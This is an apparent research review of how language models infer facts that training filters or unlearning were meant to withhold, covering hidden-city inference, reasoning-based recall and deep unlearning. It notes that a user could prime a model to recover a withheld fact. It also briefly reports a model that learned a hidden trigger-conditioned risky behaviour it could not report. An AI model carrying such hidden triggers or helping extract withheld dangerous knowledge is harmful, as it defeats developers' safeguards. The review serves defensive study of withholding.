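The training data had 25,225 items, or 5,045 for each city. For each city, 5,000 of the items came from asking two types of question about 500 known cities, with five wordings of each question. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so a model could not get the answer from a close neighbour.

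The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. An error of this kind has a standard deviation of 400/√12 ≈ 115 km. Fitting a position to n such distances, measured from places in all directions, leaves a typical error in each coordinate of about

$$115 \times \sqrt{2/n}\ \text{km}$$

With 500 distances this is about 7 km, which is easily enough to identify Paris. The data therefore still contained the city's identity, by the standard of the data processing inequality, and the experiment measured how much of that information a model could use.

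Across ten fine-tuning runs, each with new code names, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average, with no chain of thought and no distances in the prompt. Random guessing among the five cities would score 20%. To check that the models were not just naming famous places, the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answer for a different code name. Accuracy was clearly above this baseline. The models could also distinguish the right country from its neighbours. When asked to choose a common food from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%. This question takes two steps, because the model must identify the country before choosing the dish.

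Two features of the experiment made the inference easier. Every training example began with a note that the code names stood for real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. The cities were also very well known. When Treutlein and colleagues used Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even though the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul, so the error was probably due to Ankara being less well known rather than to its location.

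### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks hide different kinds of fact.

| Task | Hidden fact | Training data | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Which of 19 functions a random name stands for | 96,000 outputs | Defined most of the simple functions, but not all |
| Mixture | Which two of five functions produced the numbers | 6,000 documents with three input-output pairs each | Poor, but above baseline |
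| Coins | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | 6,000 flips of four coins | Slight but consistent sensitivity to the difference |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | 32,000 sums, giving only whether each was odd or even | 80% probability on the right value |

In the functions task, the model saw only lines of code that printed a function's output for some input. It could still write a definition of the function, even for some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which is an exception to the reversal failure. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this exception to the model already being able to invert simple functions.

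The results were erratic. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign that it could define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently learned that the function added a small number but could not state which number. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the model did better on x − 1. The models also struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

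The mixture task tested whether a model needs a name to attach the hidden fact to. Each document used one of two functions without naming it or mentioning that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but usually failed to pick the two functions from a list of five. They still did better than the baseline, so a name helps but is not essential.

Distinguishing a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of documents could show which coin was used. All the models answered that 80% was more likely, whichever coin they had trained on. But those trained on the 80% coin answered with more confidence, which let the researchers identify the coin in 22 of 24 cases. The models also overestimated the bias, giving the 80% coin a more than 90% chance of landing on its favoured side.

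Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 observations for each hidden fact about a city or function, and 1,500 for each one about a coin. They did not look for the smallest number that would work, so these experiments don't show how many clues a filter could safely leave behind.

### Training against prompting

Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 relevant training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, again without a chain of thought. The model did worse than after fine-tuning on every task, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. This is the opposite of the pattern for reversing a fact or joining two facts, which is easy for a model when the premises are in the prompt and hard when they are only in the training data.

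The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used many more documents than the prompts did. But going from 10 documents to 200 in the prompt made little or no difference, so the smaller number is probably not the main reason prompting did worse. Treutlein and colleagues also did not try to optimise the prompts, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in early tests with documents in the prompt. Even so, if GPT-3.5 can't find the city from 200 distances in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to be recalling distances and working out the city when someone asks, so it must have done most of the inference during training.

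GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. They left out the functions task because of the cost. In the city task, GPT-4 also predicted the distances more accurately, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km. On coins, mixtures and parity, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered questions about the hidden fact better, so the larger model seems to have been better at using what it had learned. OpenAI does not disclose how the two models or their fine-tuning differ, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of size. On the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was better at stating the hidden values than the 70-billion-parameter version.

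### Why induction can succeed where joining fails

A coin gives the simplest case of how training can do the inference. Suppose a model stores one number θ for the coin and predicts heads with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let p be the true probability of heads. One training step of size η changes θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(y - P), \qquad \text{which averages} \qquad \eta\,(p - P)$$

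If p is 0.8 and the model starts at P = 0.5, a head raises θ by 0.5η and a tail lowers it by the same amount. Heads are four times as common, so the average step is 0.8 × 0.5η − 0.2 × 0.5η = 0.3η. The steps keep adding up until P reaches 0.8. No document gives the bias and the model never calculates it, but it ends up in θ because that is where the loss is lowest. (The real models overshot to above 90%, which this account does not explain.)

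The hidden city works similarly, but the model adjusts a whole internal representation of "City 50337" instead of a single number. Making that representation behave more like Paris improves the predicted distances to Santiago, Kinshasa and hundreds of other places at once. The model already connects Paris with France and French food, so it can answer questions about those as well. Evans describes this as reasoning that happens partly during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

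Training on the two sentences about Mara and Teo has no such effect, because linking Mara to Lisbon doesn't make either sentence more probable. The functions task shows the contrast within a single experiment. GPT-3.5 could often work out a function from thousands of outputs, but when applying one such function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even after practice with compositions of other functions.

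The parity task is weaker evidence of combining clues than it first seems, and it may not be the exception to this account that it appears to be. If a model treats every variable as equally likely to be 0 or 1, a sum of four different variables gives it no information about any one of them, so training on that sum doesn't push the model toward either value. But Treutlein and colleagues drew the variables for each sum with replacement, and a variable that appears twice cancels out. About 18% of the five-variable sums therefore reduce to a single variable and reveal its value. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, there would be roughly 240 such examples for each variable. A model could learn the values from these examples and then use them to make sense of the other sums.

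The same account predicts that a model will sometimes make an inference that looks like joining two facts. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, a model that stores a height for each person will raise A's and lower C's, and can compare A with C directly. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small networks and 40 people on one ordering of seven items. Both compared items more accurately the further apart they were in the ordering, as expected if each item has a stored position. A chain of separate steps should instead get less accurate with distance, and accuracy fell this way for new items whose order appeared only in the prompt. Of 18 language models, 15 showed both trends: accuracy rose with distance for real rankings, such as countries by population, and fell with distance for invented rankings given in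 the prompt.

Some models find structure even in arbitrary links, such as a list of marriages, that don't lie on a scale as heights and populations do. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had small models memorise the links of a large network made up of many separate paths from a central point. They also trained the models to trace the whole path to some of the endpoints, and the models could then trace the paths to endpoints they had not practised. The models had arranged the items on a kind of internal map, where items several links apart could be close together even if they never appeared together in training. Such a map formed even without path-tracing practice.

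This weakens the claim that a model will not join facts unless training rewards it for doing so. However, the evidence comes from symbols rather than text, and for large networks the models had to learn each link in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not know why models form the map instead of simply memorising the links, so they cannot predict when it will form in a language model.

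### A single added vector

If training on each document changes the same internal variable, changing only that variable should be enough to teach a model the hidden fact. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They froze the model and trained a single vector, which they added to its internal state at one layer wherever the code name appeared.

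The vector was enough for the model to answer questions about hidden cities and functions that had not been in the training data. Because the rest of the model was frozen, there was nowhere to store thousands of separate distances, so the vector must have captured something that accounts for them together. The researchers also studied LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a frozen model. When they applied it to a single layer, the addition pushed the model's internal state along nearly the same line at every word, much as a fixed vector would. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the concept and that training finds a way to activate it.

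Three of their results fit less well:

- When they applied LoRA to all the layers, the model learned the training data but could hardly answer any questions about the hidden city or function. They suggest that using one layer works better because it leaves less room for overfitting.
- The obvious vector to learn is the difference between the model's state for "Tokyo" and its state for the code name. Adding that difference does work at early layers, but the vectors that training found usually pointed in quite different directions, and they also varied from one run to the next. Many different changes can evidently have the same effect, so the model does not simply move the code name to where "Tokyo" is.
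- In another task, they trained the model to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. It learned this behaviour almost perfectly but could not report that it had a trigger.

The first of these matters most for withholding, because pretraining changes all the layers. A pretrained model might therefore memorise scattered clues without inferring the hidden fact. But pretraining involves far more text than a model can memorise, which should favour solutions that account for many documents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did infer hidden facts after ordinary fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, though OpenAI does not say which weights that changes.

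Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the test on a related ability. Models that learn to write insecure code can describe their code as insecure, although no training example describes it that way. A fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model gave such descriptions 85% of the time, and a single trained vector produced them 87% of the time. The vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were almost unrelated, so each hidden fact seems to need its own vector. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the same structure to train models to report what they learned in fine-tuning.

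The vector experiments extend the result to newer open models, but only moderate-sized ones. GPT-4, from 2023, appears to be the strongest model with published results on the hidden-city task. It did better than GPT-3.5, so the leading models of 2026 may well do better still.

### Tests that models fail

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They taught a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that one invented person was born in a certain year and that another was born in the same year as the first, then asked for the second person's birth year. The model scored 5.0%, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. It scored 100% when both facts were in the prompt. Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did similarly badly without the facts in the prompt.

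This does not contradict the hidden-city result, because here each birth year follows from two statements about invented people, and no large set of other documents depends on it. The result is closer to the two-hop failures that Balesni and colleagues found. However, Balesni and colleagues had some success when they put the two facts next to each other in the same training text, whereas when Hu and colleagues did this, the score rose only to 6.0%.

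Tests of abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, have given mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of these chatbots, and asked the model for its name.

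GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples, and this rose to at least 84% after one or more German answers. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and seeing words that begin with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. A model that had first read the descriptions reached 50% after four stages, compared with seven for a model that had not read them. The model that had read them also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this faded as training went on.

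Abduction is less of a threat to withholding knowledge than inferring a hidden city is. The training data contained an explicit description of how Pangolin behaves, and the model only had to recognise when it applied. If a developer had removed that description, the model would have had nothing to apply. However, abduction could help a model use a dangerous fact that the filter missed, even if the user didn't mention it.

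### Indirect traces that a filter leaves behind

A filter that removes only explicit statements would have deleted "City 50337 is Paris" but kept every distance. Even if 90% of the distances were deleted at random, the remaining 50 would fix the city's position to within about 23 km. Nobody has tested whether GPT-3.5 could still find the city with so few.

A user also doesn't need to know which facts to combine, as they would with a two-hop failure. They can just ask what City 50337 is.

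If facts follow a pattern, a filter that misses some of the explicit statements can be almost as bad as one that misses all of them. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters where a set of invented people lived, and what language 20% of them spoke. A few examples of each pairing of place and language were enough for all five models to nearly always rank the right language first among ten possible answers for the remaining 80%. Most of the models also learned invented patterns, such as people in a certain country using a certain programming language. A model can therefore fill in facts that an imperfect filter removed, but it can just as easily fill in false ones, and a user may be unable to tell them apart.

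How far these results apply to dangerous knowledge depends on how closely the remaining text resembles the training documents in the experiments. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models in one short run on thousands of similar documents, which all used the same code name for the hidden item. Clues about a laboratory method would be fewer, use different terms and be spread among billions of unrelated documents. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that the greater variety of pretraining text might make such inferences easier.

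The hidden facts were also things the models could already represent, such as a famous city or a simple sum. This suggests that the most exposed secrets are those with familiar answers. An example is the identity of a well-known chemical that a paper refers to by a code name, when many documents report measurements of it. A new procedure with many steps is probably much safer, because the model has no existing concept of it that training could connect to the documents.

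For an exposed fact, a developer would do better to remove every document about the coded item than to look for sentences that identify it. Asking the trained model directly is a useful further check, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned the fact, since the models that could not define x + 5 could still calculate it.

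## What written-out reasoning recovers

Models fail at reversed and two-hop questions mostly when they have to answer directly. A model that can write out its reasoning first gets most two-hop questions right if it knows both facts. Reversed questions also become easier, but some stay hard because writing helps much more when the question gives the model a fact to start from.

### Chaining and searching

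Writing out the steps fixes two-hop failures because it turns the bridge entity into a token. Once a model has written "Mara's supervisor is Teo", it can use the name Teo to start a second lookup, which leads to Lisbon. Both lookups run in the direction the model learned the facts, and the extra step takes about 10 tokens.

A reversed question usually has no such chain. If the data contains only "Mara's supervisor is Teo" and a user asks whom Teo supervises, the model can't look up the answer starting from Teo. It can still search by proposing employees one at a time and recalling each one's supervisor, which is the direction it learned, until it finds one supervised by Teo. With 1,000 employees and 10 tokens per check, checking the whole list takes 10,000 tokens, and reaching the right name takes about 5,000 on average. A current reasoning model can generate that many, but the number of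 tokens grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The search also fails if the model never proposes Mara.

Errors add up over a long search as well. Suppose a model goes through N candidates in random order and stops at the first one it accepts. If it accepts each wrong candidate with probability f and the right one with probability v, it ends on the right answer with probability

$$\frac{v}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(1-f)^k = v\,\frac{1-(1-f)^N}{Nf}$$

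A model that checks candidates one at a time can fail by accepting a wrong one before it reaches the right one. If it always recognises the right candidate and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it succeeds 58% of the time with 120 candidates but only 10% of the time with 1,000. To succeed more than 60% of the time with 1,000 candidates, it could wrongly accept only about one in a thousand.

### Reasoning over invented facts

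In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested both chaining and searching. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents about invented categories, with facts structured like "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" but using made-up words. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers, to train the model to write out what it could recall before answering.

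Another model generated a few examples of such reasoning. Its instructions matched the way models store facts in one direction. At each step, it could recall only facts whose subject was the item under consideration. If those facts didn't help, it could guess other items and check them one by one.

On questions that required joining two facts, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did equally well on a second set of invented categories, which it had seen only in documents and never in practice questions, so with written steps it had learned a general method. In the experiments on direct answers, by contrast, small models could join facts only if their training had already used those facts in combination.

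The reasoning model did well on reversed questions when the documents offered another route to the answer. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a route. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might work out that eagles are a type of bird from another training sentence, "eagles have wings". When the only way to answer was to reverse a single sentence, the reasoning model did much worse than the model with the documents in its prompt.

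Chaudhry and colleagues also used the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even when the model had 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model answered some questions, though its success rate on a single attempt was low. One question it answered correctly asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled one celebrity after another, rejected those whose descriptions did not fit, and reached Dominic Mullins as the 23rd different name out of a possible 120. It repeated several names and twice gave two people the same description, so some of what it recalled was probably false.

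The experiment made this search easier than usual, because the training data included practice at naming a random person from the list. A pretrained model has no such practice with the people in an obscure document and may rarely write their names unprompted. Allen-Zhu and Li found that chain of thought did not help with reverse lookups among their 100,000 invented people. It probably helped here because the list was shorter and the model had been trained to guess and check.

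### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Off-the-shelf models show a similar pattern on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote ten questions about each fact and collected eight answers to each question from every model, with and without reasoning. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, meaning they could reproduce a fact when given the passage it appeared in. But without reasoning, they did not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts.

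Larger models mainly encode more facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor worked out fell from 85% to 23%. The share it encoded but could not recall, even with reasoning, rose from 13% to 32%.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had encoded. Reasoning added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

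That result is much better than the one on invented celebrities, partly because of how Calderon and colleagues wrote their questions. Each reversed question needed a single right answer, so they often added a detail. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asked which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered there. A model that reasons can list Cortellesi's films and check each one instead of searching every film it knows. Wikipedia facts are also well enough known that other pages may state them in the opposite order.

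In multiple-choice tests, the models recognised the answers to reversed questions at least as well as the answers to direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but the multiple-choice results do not establish this. As the experiments of Lin, Fu and colleagues suggested, the options let a model start from each candidate and recall the fact in the direction it learned. The model then has to check only the four candidates the question supplies.

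### What the recovery rates mean for withholding

The most relevant comparison for withholding is between encoded and unencoded facts. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts that the models had not encoded. The paper gives this lower share as 5 to 15% in one place and 5 to 20% in another. Its figures for each model work out at 4 to 19%, which supports the wider range.

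| Model | Encoded facts recovered | Unencoded facts recovered | Number of unencoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 16% | about 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53% | 7% | about 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 4% | about 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 6% | about 190 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 13% | about 165 |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 17% | about 100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 19% | about 365 |

The figures for unencoded facts come from small samples, because the best models encode nearly every fact in the test. Gemini 3 Pro's 16% is about six facts.

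The low recovery rate for unencoded facts in this test is evidence about independent facts, and it does not show that a withheld fact will stay out of reach when other facts imply it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a reader could not guess from the surrounding passage, and most of them do not follow from other facts. A model that has not stored such a fact usually has no premises from which to derive it. The data processing inequality already limits how well reasoning can recover independent facts.

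A fact implied by two others would also count as unencoded, but the model may have stored both premises. Greenblatt's results are a better guide to that case. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly all of his combined questions, although it had probably never seen most of the answers stated. The higher recovery rate is also more relevant for a reversed fact, because the training data states the fact in the other direction.

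Withheld facts that follow from rare premises have some protection even when a model can reason. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages. It could recall 63.3% of those encoded facts directly and about 83% with reasoning, so it could use about 79% of the rare facts (0.945 × 0.834). If a withheld fact followed from two such facts, and the model recalled each independently, it would have both premises about 62% of the time.

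This estimate may be too low, because the test required correct answers in both directions, while a chain needs each fact in only one direction. But it may be too high for specialised knowledge, since even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably more prominent than a single sentence in a technical paper.

Training to reason also seems to matter. Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 are not reasoning models, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to think step by step. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 recovered about 34% of the encoded facts it had missed, and the largest Gemma model about 21%. With this prompting, the Gemma models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer reliably. These models differ from the others in many ways, so training to reason may not be the only cause of the difference.

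### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Most of these Wikipedia questions need only one lookup, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently when they reasoned. They therefore rule out the idea that reasoning helps these models mainly by making their answers more varied, which would give them more chances to be right.

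Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two other causes. They used models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off, and two sets of 1,000 factual questions: difficult short-answer questions from SimpleQA-Verified and templated questions from EntityQuestions. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more from reasoning than simple ones, although the sets contained few multi-step questions.

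Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from that of the computation it allows. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the length of the text mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode.

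With its own reasoning, the model scored about 0.28 and 0.57. On a single attempt, most of the gain seems to have come from extra computation, as it did with filler tokens in two-hop questions. Over many attempts, however, real reasoning scored clearly higher than empty text of any length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of empty text increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

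The second cause is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain that reasoning had brought over repeated attempts. Empty text of the same length recovered much less.

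When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name. Given the first nine kings from its own reasoning, it correctly named Birendra. Given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. A list of kings in order is itself a chain of steps leading to the answer. Someone looking for a withheld fact could deliberately prime the model by first asking for everything it knows about the subject.

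Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because it may invent those facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, against 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because difficult questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The difference was smaller but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

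When a model infers a fact from others it recalls, a false premise can lead to a confident wrong answer, and the person asking may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Choosing only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking those facts requires a search tool or an expert, and either might supply the missing fact anyway.

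Developers can also train models to recall better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

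The trained model often gave the right answer earlier, without any clear improvement in its reasoning. It could also have learned some new facts from the training questions, although it did not train on the test questions. The small gain on SimpleQA suggests that this kind of training does little for obscure facts, at least in a model of this size.

### Training on written-out implications

A model can write out the implications of its training documents once and then train on what it wrote. After that, it can recall the implied facts directly instead of reasoning them out every time a user asks a question.

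Lampinen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The local method gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and inferences. Its prompt showed the model how to reverse a fact, with an example that turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". The global method put the whole training set in the prompt and asked for the consequences of one document given all the others, so only this method can join facts from separate documents.

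On the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning scored near zero on reversed questions. Putting all the documents in the prompt scored close to perfect, and fine-tuning on data that included the written-out inferences did almost as well. On invented categories, the extra text also improved answers to questions that required combining two facts, sometimes beyond what the model could do with the documents in its prompt. These tests only compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to some wrong ones. When Chaudhry and colleagues required models to produce complete lists of answers, the same kind of extra text gave weaker results until they added reinforcement learning.

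Writing out implications works less well when the prompt does not indicate which ones matter. In deductive closure training, Akyürek and colleagues used one general prompt for every kind of implication and trained Llama 2 7B on the results. After learning who a celebrity's mother or father was, the model named the child 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. For invented celebrities and their descriptions, reverse accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other. A general prompt may well produce "Karen Lawrence is the child's mother" in several forms without producing the sentence a later question needs.

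They also trained the model on new facts that contradicted old ones, then asked it questions that required combining a new fact with something it had already learned. For example, when the prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who is the prime minister's spouse?" With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after the best version of deductive closure training, in which it first recalled facts related to the new one and then wrote out what followed from them together. With 1,000 new facts, the best score fell to 15.4%.

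This experiment resembles how an implied fact could get back into filtered data. A developer might remove the conclusion but leave one premise in a document, when the model that writes the new text has already learned the other premise. The conclusion would then appear in the new text even if the two premises never appeared together in a prompt.

More recent work has made the process more automatic. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They had Qwen 2.5 models generate paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers about each item, then trained the models on this text. Training on paraphrases helped little. Training on questions and answers worked best, and on mathematics and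 coding the larger models then did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt.

When Park and colleagues placed the news item before the questions and answers in the same training example, the benefit almost disappeared. A likely reason is that the model can already predict the answers with the news in view, so the training loss pushes it less toward them. In the simple table model used earlier, the push toward a right answer is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that answer. If P is 0.95 with the news in view and 0.05 without it, the push is 19 times as large without the news.

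The same effect may help explain why, in the experiment on 100,000 invented people, sentences that joined two facts barely helped when they always named the bridge entity. Once a sentence has named the friend, the model can predict the friend's birthday from the friend alone, so learning a link from the first person to the birthday would barely improve its predictions. Training on complete chains of thought may therefore do less to expose an implied fact than training on the conclusion alone.

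Some systems now generate implications from every passage. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) prompts a model for a list of implications that follow "directly or indirectly" from a passage, and in one version for a very long list. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses this approach and trains on up to 30 such sequences per passage, plus the passage itself. Because each prompt contains only one passage, the generated implications are more likely to include a reversed fact, or one that combines the passage with common knowledge, than a fact that depends on two obscure documents.

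Training on implications did no better than ordinary fine-tuning when Chaudhry and colleagues tested it on a second set of invented facts whose implications nobody had written out. The model had learned the added statements but no general way to infer others, a limitation that reasoning does not have.

A developer can use this limitation by also filtering the text a model writes, because a document filter can catch an implied fact once the model has stated it explicitly.

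Reinforcement learning leaves a gap in this defence, because the reasoning a model writes during training never passes through the document filter. If the model derives a withheld fact on the way to a right answer, the reward can strengthen that fact along with the rest of the reasoning. Chaudhry and colleagues saw this risk in their experiment and used separate prompts to keep the test facts out of the reasoning they rewarded. A developer who withholds facts would have to screen the model's reasoning as well.

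## Deleted facts that the remaining facts still imply

Unlearning means removing a fact from a model after training. Researchers can use it to test directly whether a missing fact can be rebuilt from the facts that remain. They delete the fact, check that the model no longer states it, and look for another way to get it from the model.

A deleted fact can reappear for different reasons. Someone may infer it from other facts the model still outputs, or the model may infer it itself. The deletion may also have only suppressed the fact, leaving it in the weights, so that no inference was needed to recover it.

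### Superficial and deep unlearning

Unlearning is superficial if it stops a model from giving the target fact but leaves other facts that imply it. It is deep if no rule derives the target from what remains. Let K be the facts that the model knows, R a set of rules, and Ω(K, R) the deductive closure, or all that follows from K under R. If a method removes the set of facts U, it has unlearned the target k

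$$\text{superficially if } k \notin K \setminus U, \qquad \text{deeply if } k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings. If the model retains the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father, the sibling relation still follows, so one of those two facts must also be deleted. The relation also follows from the facts that Molly is Ron's mother and that she is Ginny's mother, so one of those must be deleted too.

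Whether deletion hides that Ron and Ginny are siblings depends on which facts the developer deletes. Deleting "Arthur is Ron's father" and "Molly is Ginny's mother" does not work, because the remaining facts still include that Molly is Ron's mother, that Arthur is Ginny's father, and that Arthur and Molly are married. Deleting both facts about Ron's parents blocks inferences through their parents. But the Weasleys have five other children, and the fact that any one of them is a brother of both Ron and Ginny also implies that the two are siblings.

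That makes seven routes through seven different people, so the developer must delete at least seven more facts. Seven are enough only if they are all of Ron's remaining links to the family, or all of Ginny's. Removing one fact deeply therefore means deleting at least eight of the 36 relationships among these nine people. Even then, the shared surname is still a clue.

### The cost of closing every route

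The researchers who introduced this distinction in 2024 taught facts about invented families to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tried to make the models deeply unlearn 55 of these facts, one at a time. For each target, they worked out minimal sets of deletions, meaning sets in which restoring any one fact would let the target be deduced again. More than half of the targets had between 6 and 17 such sets, and some sets contained more than ten facts.

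The researchers tested four unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the target sentence, which raises the model's loss on it. This could remove a single fact with little harm to the rest, but removing the facts that implied it did much more harm. The researchers measured recall, the share of a minimal set that a method removed, using the set it came closest to removing. They also measured how many unrelated facts the model still got right.

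No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of unrelated facts kept. When recall was at least 80%, the two larger models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, kept 63% to 77% of the unrelated facts under the three better methods, and the two smaller models kept 41% to 66%. Under the fourth method, every model kept 21% or less. Even in the best case, deleting one fact removed almost a quarter of the unrelated facts, and the losses were heavier among family relationships than among birthplaces or jobs. Complete deep unlearning would probably remove more, because a recall of 80% can leave in place a fact from which the deleted one can still be deduced.

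Real facts do not come with a complete list of rules. A model may lack the fact of who runs a company but still contain the facts of who chairs its meetings and signs its decisions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore searched each unlearned model for facts connected to the deleted one. They took 200 target facts per model from a public database and used the same database to find candidate related facts. They asked the model about each candidate, with the options yes, no and unknown, and kept those it answered with reasonable confidence. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well chains of up to three of these facts supported the target.

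The effectiveness score is the proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning, so a fall from 5 to 3 gives 0.4. In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge saw the related facts than when it saw only the model's confidence in the target. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because they come from methods that had hardly worked, such as one whose score fell from 0.037 to −0.003. Where a method had removed the targets fairly well and left most neighbouring facts alone, the score fell by a smaller percentage, for example from 0.690 to 0.585 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.702 to 0.534 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

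In one case, deletion left a model with low confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an architect may work for a company without designing all its buildings. Three PhD students rated 50 such sets of facts, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's.

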